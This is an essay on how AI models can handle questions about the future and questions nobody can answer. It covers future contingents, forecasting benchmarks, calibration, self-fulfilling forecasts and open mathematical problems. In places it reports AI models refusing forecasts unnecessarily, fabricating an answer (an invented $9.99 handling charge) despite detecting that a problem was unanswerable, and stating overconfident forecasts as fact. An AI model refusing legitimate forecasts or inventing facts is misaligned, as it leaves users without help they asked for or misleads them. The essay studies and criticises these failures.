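| Confidence that "heads" is true now | 50% if there is one actual future, 0% if open statements aren't true | 50% |
| Belief about the physical chance of heads | 50% | Fails: the chance is now 0% or 100% |
| Weight of the branches that lead on from now and contain heads | 50% | Fails: every branch has the same result |
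| Weight of the whole histories, past and future, that fit the evidence and contain heads | 50% | 50% |

Physical chance cannot explain why someone is 50% confident that a coin hidden under a cup landed heads, because that person knows the chance is now either 0% or 100%. We could average those two chances, but we would have to weight each by how confident the person is in it, and that confidence is what we wanted to explain.

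The last row gives the right result because it allows for two kinds of possibility. Cariani, in *Human Foreknowledge*, calls an outcome historically possible if the facts so far leave it open, and epistemically possible if what someone knows leaves it open. Before noon, heads and tails are possible in both senses for the first coin. For the coin under the cup, only one result is still historically possible, though both are epistemically possible for us. Weighing whole histories covers both cases without deciding whether predictions are true in advance.

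Belief about *evidential* probability, meaning how strongly the evidence supports heads, also gives 50% for both coins. This account has trouble with a different case. Suppose a reliable witness looks under the cup and gives us a note in a code we can't read. We now know that our evidence strongly supports either heads or tails, but not which. It still seems right to be 50% confident in heads, even though we don't think the evidence supports heads to degree 50%. Lennertz defends the account against such cases in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*

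A stranger who offers to bet heavily on the coin under the cup may have looked at it, so the offer is a reason to reconsider the 50% estimate. The same offer on the noon toss doesn't provide that reason, because nobody can have seen the result yet. Similarly, a sudden change in the betting on an award may reflect a leak if the judges have already voted.

### What follows for a reply

A forecast can turn out right or wrong whichever side of this dispute is correct. After the 2028 election, "X won" will be a statement about the past, and it will be true or false under all of the replies. A forecaster's 70% can be scored against that statement without settling whether "X will win" was true beforehand. So "the question has no answer yet" is no reason to refuse a forecast. That claim is also contested, whereas a model can say "the vote hasn't taken place", which is true on every view and tells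 the user more.

The views disagree about whether a flat "X will win" can be a correct assertion today. If there is one actual future, the statement is true today provided X goes on to win. While the outcome is open, the statement isn't true on Łukasiewicz's or Thomason's view, and it is false on Prior's Peircean reading of *will*. MacFarlane would judge the statement not true today, but would judge the same statement true after X wins.

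Those who deny that "The sun will rise tomorrow" is true today, because something could conceivably prevent the sunrise, have to explain why it still seems a perfectly good thing to say. MacFarlane concedes that this problem affects his side as much as Todd's. One response is to evaluate an assertion relative to two times, so that a prediction works a little like a bet that later events decide. *Future Contingents, Indeterminacy and Context* (2015) attributes this response to the logician Nuel Belnap and colleagues.

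The same difficulty arises for knowledge. If predictions are neither true nor false, and only truths can be known, then nobody knows that a crystal glass dropped from the tenth floor will shatter. Cariani avoids this conclusion by holding that the prediction is either true or false, but that it may be indeterminate which. It may then also be indeterminate whether anyone knows it.

A model can set aside most of this debate about truth unless the user asks about it, and decide how firmly to speak based on the probability. If X has a 70% chance of winning, a flat "X will win" is a poor reply on any of the views, because it hides the 30% chance that X won't. Tomorrow's sunrise is so likely that expressing doubt about it would only distract the user.

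An outcome that is not yet settled differs in an important way from one that is settled but not yet known. The tense of a question or statement doesn't show which kind of outcome it concerns. "John will be in London by now", an example from Cariani and Santorio, is about where John is at this moment. "Who will win the prize tonight?" may be about a winner whose name is already in a sealed envelope. The outcome of an election becomes settled but unknown when the polls close, apart from disputes over which ballots count.

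As with the coin toss and the village census, a reply that gives a probability should show whether the outcome is still open or already fixed but unknown. Before the vote, a model could reply, "I think X has about a 70% chance of winning, but the campaign could still change that." After voting ends, it could say, "The result is probably fixed already, but the count isn't finished. Based on the polls, I think there's about a 70% chance that X has won. The first official results will be a better guide than my estimate."

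## Answering questions about the future with forecasts

Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding can pay £100 to insure against losing £1,000 if a storm stops it. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of a storm is above roughly 10%. If they ask a model whether there will be a storm, the answer "nobody can know" can't help them choose, because it is equally true whether the chance is 2% or 30%. Many people who ask about the future also have to act before they know the outcome, and an estimate would help them.

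One argument for answering "nobody can know" is that people act on forecasts, so a bad forecast can do more harm than none. The strength of this argument depends on how predictable the outcome is and how well models forecast.

### How predictable the outcome is

| Question, asked in December 2026 | How predictable it is | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| When is the next total solar eclipse? | Practically certain | 2 August 2027, across southern Spain and North Africa |
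| Will the 2028 Olympics take place in 2028? | Scheduled, with rare disruptions | About 97% |
| How many people will live in this town next year? | A steady trend | 50,200 to 50,600, with 80% confidence |
| Which party will win the US presidency in 2028? | A one-off event with some precedents | A probability for each party |
| Will this ticket win the lottery jackpot? | Pure chance with known odds | 1 in 45,057,474, for six numbers out of 59 |
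| Will Americans catch half as many colds by 2040? | Few precedents and a long wait | 5% to 10% |

A model can say that the eclipse will happen without giving a probability, just as it can for tomorrow's sunrise. It can't be as sure whether clouds will hide the eclipse, and this far ahead, the best available answer is how often the sky there is clear in early August.

Scheduled events don't always happen on time, and the base rate measures how often they fail to. Of the 33 Summer Olympics planned from 1896 to 2024, 29 took place in the planned year. World wars cancelled three and a pandemic delayed one, which is a failure rate of 12%. But the Games are less than two years away, so a forecaster who sees no sign of a world war or a pandemic should put the chance of failure well below 12%.

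A model should answer a question about a trend with a range. The invented town in the table has 50,000 people and grew by between 0.4% and 1.2% in eight of the last ten years, so that is the 80% range for next year's growth. If each year's growth were independent of the last, the range for total growth over four years would be about twice as wide. In practice it should be wider still, because a new housing estate or a factory closure affects growth for several years in a row.

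If someone asks which lottery numbers will come up, a good reply is that nobody can know, along with the odds. As with a fair coin, no research will improve on those odds.

The question about colds comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post. Two AI forecasting systems put the chance at 7% and 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster said 5% to 10%. According to one system, success would require defeating more than 200 viruses, finishing trials in time and persuading people to use the product against a mild illness. Four independent steps, each with even odds, would all succeed only about 6% of the time. The forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three may rest on the same facts. Nobody can score them until 2040, and the question may be hard to resolve even then because, according to the same system, the United States doesn't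 routinely count colds.

Each reply, except those about the eclipse and the lottery, should also give the base rate behind the number, what would change the number and the date of the forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that decision-makers can do little with a bare probability because they need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. A model should be more tentative about what would change its forecast than about the forecast itself. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that how well AI systems handle "if this happens, how likely is that?" is still an open research question.

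A forecast's date lets the reader judge how outdated it is. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents AI forecasts of political events alongside experts' forecasts, warns that the forecasts date from different days, and marks the questions that have changed since. A model without a search tool should give the month its information ends, since that is the true date of its forecast.

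### How well forecasting systems do

The strongest results come from systems built for forecasting, which have a language model run many searches and then combine several estimates. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares these systems with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Half its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from data such as share prices, and half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

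In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Comparing the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

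Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the institute claims only that parity is likely. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the latest models answer entirely different questions. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

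The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had also forecast when parity would occur, with a central estimate of November 2026 and a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. The July result came four months before the central estimate but well inside the range.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a more recent comparison. Its professional forecasters and the AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. For each season, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. If the professionals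 gave the outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and −1.25 means about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring result is based on 99 questions and has a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports an even closer result, with a p-value of 0.935. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

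Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. "Equal" is consistent with both sets of results, but Metaculus's team comparison doesn't support "beat", because the bots have not yet finished ahead in it.

These results don't transfer directly to a chatbot. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals. Metaculus's own bots give a general-purpose model a news summary and a standard prompt, and none of them reached the top ten. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

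### The case against parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them, whereas the company's own teams discuss and revise theirs. *Not So Fast* also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really data questions. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a further concern that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human mark by luck.

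Good Judgment's most serious charge is that models copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested how much forecasters improve on the market price. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. This comparison used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the entries were shown, although Dominus describes the entries as losing to that older price. In a separate comparison that did use the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster who copied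 it.

Both findings are compatible with parity. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and they and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. Dominus accepts the institute's claim but objects to how others have repeated it.

The complaint about old human forecasts does not apply to the Metaculus results. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human comparison fresh and noted that the professionals had won every time "by a large margin". In the spring and summer results, published later, that margin was almost zero. Good Judgment's point that Metaculus asks only short-term questions is still valid, so parity over a few months is little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

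Copying also matters less to users than to researchers. Repeating a market's price is useful and honest if the reply credits the market, as in "betting markets put this at 70%". But most questions people ask have no market. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without prices, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With prices they scored 68.1, while copying the price would have scored about 71.

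### Models without search

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) measured how much search helps one forecasting system by removing parts of the system. Without access to market prices, the system's Brier score on market questions was about 0.05 with search and 0.10 without it. Search made no clear difference on dataset questions, since the system still had tools that fetched the relevant data. The test used past events, with filters to keep later information out.

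Models without search or data tools forecast poorly in late 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, since replaced by newer ones, on 300 questions from the prediction exchange Kalshi. The test, KalshiBench, asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". Calibration error here is the average absolute gap, not the average squared gap, between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

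| Model | Calibration error | Brier score | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |

Always forecasting the base rate of 40% would have scored 0.24, and only Claude did better. Nel concludes that the models were severely overconfident and that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 worse.

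The last two columns cast doubt on how severe the problem was. A model that answers "no" should put the probability of "yes" below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once, so it was probably stating its confidence in its answer rather than the probability of "yes". Three other models seem to have done the same part of the time, much as models misread the confidence scale in EHQ-3000. A fairer measure compares each model's average confidence in its answer with its accuracy. GPT-5.2 averaged 80% confidence and 65% accuracy, and Claude averaged 74% and 69%. Both were still overconfident, but by much less than in the headline figures.

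The Claude models that barely beat the base rate in Li and colleagues' study also worked without search, and their scores varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sport. A model that can't search should therefore stay close to the base rate unless it has a specific reason to depart from it.

### One forecast, worked through

In December 2026, someone might ask a model with a June 2026 cutoff and no search tool whether the Republicans will keep the presidency in 2028. Metaculus prompts its own bots to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about. It also recommends giving extra weight to the status quo.

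The vote is on 7 November 2028, about 23 months away. Past elections are a better starting point than the status quo, because an election forces a choice and the sitting president can't run again. The status quo is more helpful for a question such as whether a government will fall this month.

| US presidential elections, 1948 to 2024 | Won by the party in the White House | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
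| All | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Those without the sitting president on the ballot | 1 of 8 | 20% |

Because the samples are small, each estimate includes one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so 1 of 8 becomes 2 of 10. The second group resembles 2028 more closely but contains only eight elections. A reasonable starting forecast is 33%, about midway between the two estimates.

The party in power did better in those eight elections than its single win suggests. Two of its seven losing candidates, in 2000 and 2016, won the national popular vote, and three others lost it by less than two percentage points. That justifies raising the estimate to about 40%. The size of this adjustment is a judgement, and another careful forecaster might settle on 35% or 45%.

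The model can then work out what would change its estimate. A 40% chance that the party in power will win means odds of 2 to 3. If a recession in 2028 is twice as likely when the party is going to lose as when it is going to win, news of a recession would cut the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%.

If the model has a search tool, it should also look up the latest polls, the results of the 2026 congressional elections and the betting odds. Few systems on ForecastBench beat the market, so if the odds implied a 50% chance, the model should move its forecast most of the way to 50%.

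The reply should avoid false precision by saying "about 40%" rather than "41.3%". On one question, whether a website would relabel the Gulf of Mexico by a certain date, the answers from Murphy's system had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs. Averaging five runs improved the system's scores, but a chatbot usually gives one answer.

A good final reply would be: "I'd give the Republicans about a 40% chance of keeping the presidency in 2028. The party in the White House has won 9 of the last 20 elections, but only 1 of the 8 in which the sitting president wasn't running. A recession in 2028 could lower my estimate to about 25%, and a popular president could raise it above half. My information ends in June 2026, so my estimate doesn't account for November's congressional elections. Betting markets will be more up to date."

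### Refusing to forecast, and forecasting as fact

Models usually give a probability when asked for one directly. In the test by Li and colleagues, five of the six models gave a usable probability for at least 1,501 of the 1,502 recent questions. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so for only 1,152, and some of the missing replies may have been refusals. There is little evidence about ordinary conversations, where people rarely ask for a probability.

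Models may refuse some questions about the future unnecessarily. AbstentionBench treats declining as the right response to its questions about the future, although it accepts some hedged answers. Developers also train models to stay neutral on politics, and a model may confuse "Who will win?" with "Who should win?", even though events will settle only the first.

The opposite fault is to present a forecast as a fact. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events at least a 90% chance, averaging 95%, but only 14 happened. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model should say "will" without a probability only when the evidence is as strong as it is for an eclipse.

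### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast may affect an election or a bank, though not an eclipse. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. If a model that millions of people use forecasts 2%, the customers stay calm, and if it forecasts 90%, they panic. Either forecast would be accurate, so the model can't choose between them on accuracy alone. If panic made failure certain, a forecast of 100% would get a perfect Brier score, better than the harmless 2% forecast would get.

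A forecast can also undermine itself. Suppose that the more confident the forecast of a candidate's victory, the more of their supporters stay at home. If the stated probability is *f*, let the true one be 0.9 − 0.2*f*. A forecast of 95% would then lower the real chance to 71%. The accurate forecast is the one that allows for its own effect:

*f* = 0.9 − 0.2*f*, so *f* = 0.75

Whenever the true probability changes smoothly with the stated one, at least one such number exists. In practice, nobody knows the formula.

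This calls for care with a small group of questions, but it is a poor reason to refuse forecasts in general. A forecast for the wedding couple can't affect the weather. An election forecast based on published polls and odds adds little to what voters can already see, and refusing to give one would leave them to interpret the polls alone. The danger is greatest when many people receive the same new forecast and can quickly bring about the outcome, as in a bank run.

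Forecasts can also mislead people without changing the outcome. Li and colleagues warn that users tend to trust precise-looking probabilities more than they should, especially in finance and policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, people will probably accept an "11% chance" from a machine that they would dismiss as false precision from a person. A model can reduce the risk by explaining what the number means. Voters could mistake a 70% chance of winning for 70% of the vote, so the model might add that candidates with that chance lose three times in ten. It should also tell investors whether the forecast adds any information beyond the market price.

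A model should separate the bank's condition from the effect of a panic: "I've found no reports that the bank is in trouble, and banks rarely fail in any given month. A rush of withdrawals could change that quickly. Deposit insurance covers savings up to a limit, so it's worth checking whether yours are below it."

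## Questions that nobody can answer

A model can still help with a question that nobody can answer, but the help it can give depends on why the answer is unavailable. If a couple planning an outdoor wedding ask in December whether it will rain on a particular Saturday in June, no forecaster can tell them, but a model can say how often it rains in that area in June. A model can also roughly estimate how many birds were in flight at noon on 1 June 1500, though no historian can say what the number was.

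### Why an answer is out of reach

| Reason | Example | What a model can still give |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is gone | How many birds were in flight at noon on 1 June 1500? | A rough range |
| Chance | When will this carbon-14 atom decay? | Exact odds |
| Chaos | Will it rain here on a certain day six months from now? | How often it rains at that time of year |
| The axioms don't settle it | Is the continuum hypothesis true? | Some proved limits |
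| Matter of taste | Is tea better than coffee? | Which one more people drink |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | A correction |
| Missing information | Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many are left? | A formula |
| The question refers to its own answer | Will you answer "no" to this question? | A reply other than yes or no |

No surviving evidence shows how many birds were in the air at a given moment in 1500, but a model can give a rough range. Estimates of today's wild bird population run from about 50 billion to 400 billion. If the population was similar in 1500 and between 1% and 10% of birds were flying, the number was between 500 million and 40 billion. Both assumptions are guesses, so the range is loose. If the user asks whether the number was odd or even, the only sensible estimate is a 50% chance of each.

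**Chance.** A carbon-14 atom has a 50% chance of decaying within about 5,700 years, or about 1 in 8,000 within the next year. No measurement of the atom would allow a better prediction.

Weather follows physical laws, but it is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly in a forecast. If the errors double every two days, they grow tenfold in about a week, so instruments ten times as precise would extend the forecast by only about a week. Meteorologists put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

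The questions about the atom and the wedding weather concern the future, since we can learn the answers by waiting. They also belong in this section because no amount of work can get us the answers sooner.

**Axioms.** The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it, provided the axioms are consistent. Some mathematicians look for new axioms that would settle the matter, while others think the question has no definite answer. The standard axioms do rule out some possibilities. If we list the infinite sizes in order, starting with the whole numbers, the real numbers could come second or third, but they can't come first or take the place right after all the finitely numbered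 places.

**Self-reference.** A model can't correctly answer "yes" or "no" to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" "Yes" is wrong because the model hasn't answered "no", and "no" is wrong because it has. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, points out that a model can still respond truthfully to a problem without a solution, for example with "Any answer is wrong for this question". Here the model should say that either answer would be wrong coming from it. A bystander who hears that reply can correctly say "no", so the question has a true answer, but the model can't give it as a "yes" or "no".

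Questions that depend on taste, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information have no factual answer until someone changes them. A question about which thing is better, for example, needs to state a purpose, such as staying awake. The false premise in the question about Einstein's second prize and the missing information in the one about Janet's eggs need more discussion, because models often answer such questions as though nothing were wrong.

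### Fitch's paradox

Some truths are unknowable no matter how much evidence survives. The American logician Frederic Fitch published a short argument for this in 1963, which philosophers call Fitch's paradox. It shows that if there is any truth that nobody ever knows, then there is also a truth that nobody could know.

Suppose the number of birds in flight was even, and nobody ever knows that it was.

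1. Then this statement is true: "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was."
2. Suppose that somebody knew this whole statement.
3. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so this person would know that the number was even.
4. This person would also know that nobody ever knows it. People can only know what is true, so nobody would know that the number was even.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. So nobody could know the statement in step 1, although it is true.

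The same argument works if the number was odd. The result is a paradox because the claim that every truth could be known seems modest, yet it implies that every truth is in fact known by somebody at some time.

Many philosophers accept that some truths are unknowable, so the argument is a problem mainly for those, such as Michael Dummett, who tie truth to what people could verify. Neil Tennant restricts the principle to truths that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes Fitch's example, but critics find the restriction ad hoc. Timothy Williamson noted that in intuitionistic logic, where disproving a statement's negation doesn't prove the statement, the argument fails to show that every truth is known. Even in that logic, the argument rules out truths that nobody ever knows, which is hard to believe about the birds. Dorothy Edgington suggested that people in a different possible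 situation could know that in ours the number was even and nobody knew it. Her critics doubt that those people could single out our situation.

Fitch's argument shows only that the combined statement is unknowable. Someone who had counted the birds would have known that the number was even. So a model can't use the paradox to decide whether a particular question is unanswerable, and needs a reason like those in the table.

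### Unsolved problems are not unknowable

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, a survey from February 2026, called it "perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics". An undated web page, You On AI Field Guide's *The Riemann Hypothesis*, described it as a wall that AI's pattern-matching "cannot cross".

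On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later after four checks:

- Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
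- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, since a flawless proof of a slightly different one would be no use.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture states, roughly, that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof also has a Lean version, and counts 372 major results in the same release. Many specialists had doubted that the conjecture was true. Another result in the release, on building quantum operations, was the opposite of what most researchers in the area expected.

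The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff includes many pages that call both problems open. It probably also includes claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but no proof that mathematicians had accepted. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and a simple rule based only on a problem's age gives about a 0.3% chance that someone will solve it in the next six months (0.5 ÷ 167.5). That estimate holds only if the people and tools working on the problem stay much the same. OpenAI began training one internal model on 28 August 2026, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September, reports that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

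Human forecasters were surprised too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. If 2035 was their median and the chance was the same every week, they gave that week a probability of about 0.15%. One miss doesn't prove that the forecasts were poor, but forecasters needed strong evidence to justify a probability that low. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the evening before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and that he warned against being sure of such things.

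In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The article was right that the result wasn't a proof, but it was a poor guide to how soon one would come. A model asked about the hypothesis that month could have given 67.2% as a lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it, along with a forecast of when a proof might come.

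There has never been a good argument that the Riemann hypothesis is beyond proof in the way the continuum hypothesis is. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, a long enough computation could confirm a zero off the critical line, which would disprove the hypothesis from the standard axioms. So a proof that it can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms would also show that it is true.

### The cost of an outdated label

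A user who is told that a solved problem is open may spend months trying to solve it, or publish a theorem that needlessly depends on an unproved assumption. Calling an open problem unknowable can do more harm, because the user may stop trying and the model won't try at all. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that its October results took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If an attempt costs £20 and a solution is worth £20,000 to the user, the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 0.1%.

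The opposite mistake, treating an unanswerable question as merely unsolved, can also waste people's time. A model that calls the continuum hypothesis "still unsolved" may encourage an amateur to look for a proof from the standard axioms, even though Cohen showed that none exists.

Test sets can still label questions as unsolved after researchers have answered them. The Known-Unknown Questions dataset has 437 questions about unsolved problems. If researchers have since solved 5% of them, a test that uses the original labels would reward a model for abstaining on about 22 questions and penalise it for answering them correctly. Developers who train on such data also teach the model that those answers don't exist.

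Adding a date and a source to each label would help. "Open as of June 2026" remains true after someone finds a proof, and the date helps a model or a test designer see when to check again. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of OpenAI's October release, also gives the date of its information and marks the results that have a Lean version.

### False premises and missing information

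A question's false premise can become true after a model's training cutoff. "Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?" had no answer until November 2026. It has one now, but a model with an earlier cutoff may still tell the user that nobody has proved it. Before rejecting a premise, a model should consider whether it could have become true since the cutoff.

When a user asks about Einstein's second Nobel Prize, the model should correct the mistake and answer the question the user probably meant: "Einstein won only one Nobel Prize, the 1921 prize in physics, which he received in 1922."

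The question about Janet's eggs comes from *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), which separates missing information from ambiguity. An ambiguous question has several readings, each with an answer, so a model can answer them all if there are only a few. A question lacks information when its one clear reading still doesn't determine the answer. If Janet started with *x* eggs, she has *x* − 1 left. The model can give that formula and ask for *x*, but asking how many she ate would be pointless, because the question already gives that number.

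QuestBench tests whether models can pick the useful question from a list. Models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly over 80% of the time on school mathematics, but under half the time on logic and planning puzzles. They often failed on puzzles they could solve when given all the information, so recognising what is missing seems to be partly a separate skill from solving the puzzle.

### Models that notice the flaw but don't say so

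Models may fail to mention missing information even when they have noticed it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on competition problems that other researchers had made unanswerable. Some lacked a key fact, while others had an impossible condition or no question. Liu, Liu and colleagues prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

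One problem asked for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗. If ⊗ means addition, the answer is 0, and if it means subtraction, the answer is −6. One model's output repeatedly raised the possibility that information was missing but never reached a conclusion. A model invented a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate an answer to a shopping problem.

The researchers looked for signs that the models recognized unanswerable problems. They interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. When interrupted, the models correctly answered "I don't know" on more than half of the problems where they had otherwise run out of space. The researchers also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence, because the request itself reveals that the problem is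 unanswerable.

Second, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only the model's internal activity. The training data came from 2,000 pairs of problems. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. So the models' internal activity contained this information, but the result doesn't show that the models used it.

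Liu and colleagues then used the probe as a trigger. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted a warning into the model's reasoning, told it not to make assumptions and let it stop early. These are the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems:

| Model | Correct "I don't know", unaided | With the intervention | Accuracy on answerable problems, unaided | With the intervention |
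|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The gains are large, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. Both parts of the intervention mattered. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B could stop early but did not get the warning, its invented answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%. Models sometimes abstained correctly but gave a wrong explanation. Qwen3-14B abstained on 78.2% of the unanswerable problems but gave the right reason on only 69.0%.

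Only a minority of the failures fit the paper's title, which suggests that the models knowingly give wrong answers. In about two thirds of the failures among the three models with a published breakdown, the model used up its 10,000 tokens without reaching a conclusion. A user would see a long delay and no answer, which is annoying but less misleading than a made-up handling charge.

These models are small and more than a year old. Ren and colleagues also found the reverse error, in which a model fails to solve a sound question and calls the question flawed. Training a model to report flaws more readily could make that error more common, so a test should include hard problems that have solutions.

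### When to call a question unanswerable

A model should say that nobody can answer a question only if it can give an argument for that. Cohen's proof and the rapid growth of errors in a weather forecast both provide one. For the birds, the argument is that nobody counted them and a bird in flight leaves no lasting trace. This is not a proof, but no one has suggested a way around it.

A question may be answerable even if everyone who has tried to answer it has failed and no method for answering it is known. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the sun from its light.

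If a model abstained whenever it was in doubt, it would avoid false claims of this kind but also withhold answers it could work out. Xu gives the example of a system that has learned that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* and that 1 + 1 = 2. When asked for 1 × 2, it should work out the answer instead of replying "I don't know", even though that calculation wasn't in its records.

A good reply to the wedding couple explains why the weather can't be known yet and then gives an estimate: "Nobody can forecast a particular day's weather six months ahead. If it rains there on about one June day in three, your chance of rain is roughly the same. You could check the forecast in the week before the wedding."

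For an open problem, the model should give the date of its information and any partial results, and say that the problem may have been solved since. A model with a June 2026 cutoff and no search tool could say, "The Riemann hypothesis was unproved when my training data ended in June 2026. AI systems have been solving long-open problems, so someone may have proved it since then, and it's worth checking recent news."

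## Private facts about people

Although no public record contains a private fact, somebody can still supply it, so a good reply depends partly on who that is.

| Who holds the fact | Example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What is my sister's name? | The user |
| A third person | What did the dentist eat this morning? | The dentist |
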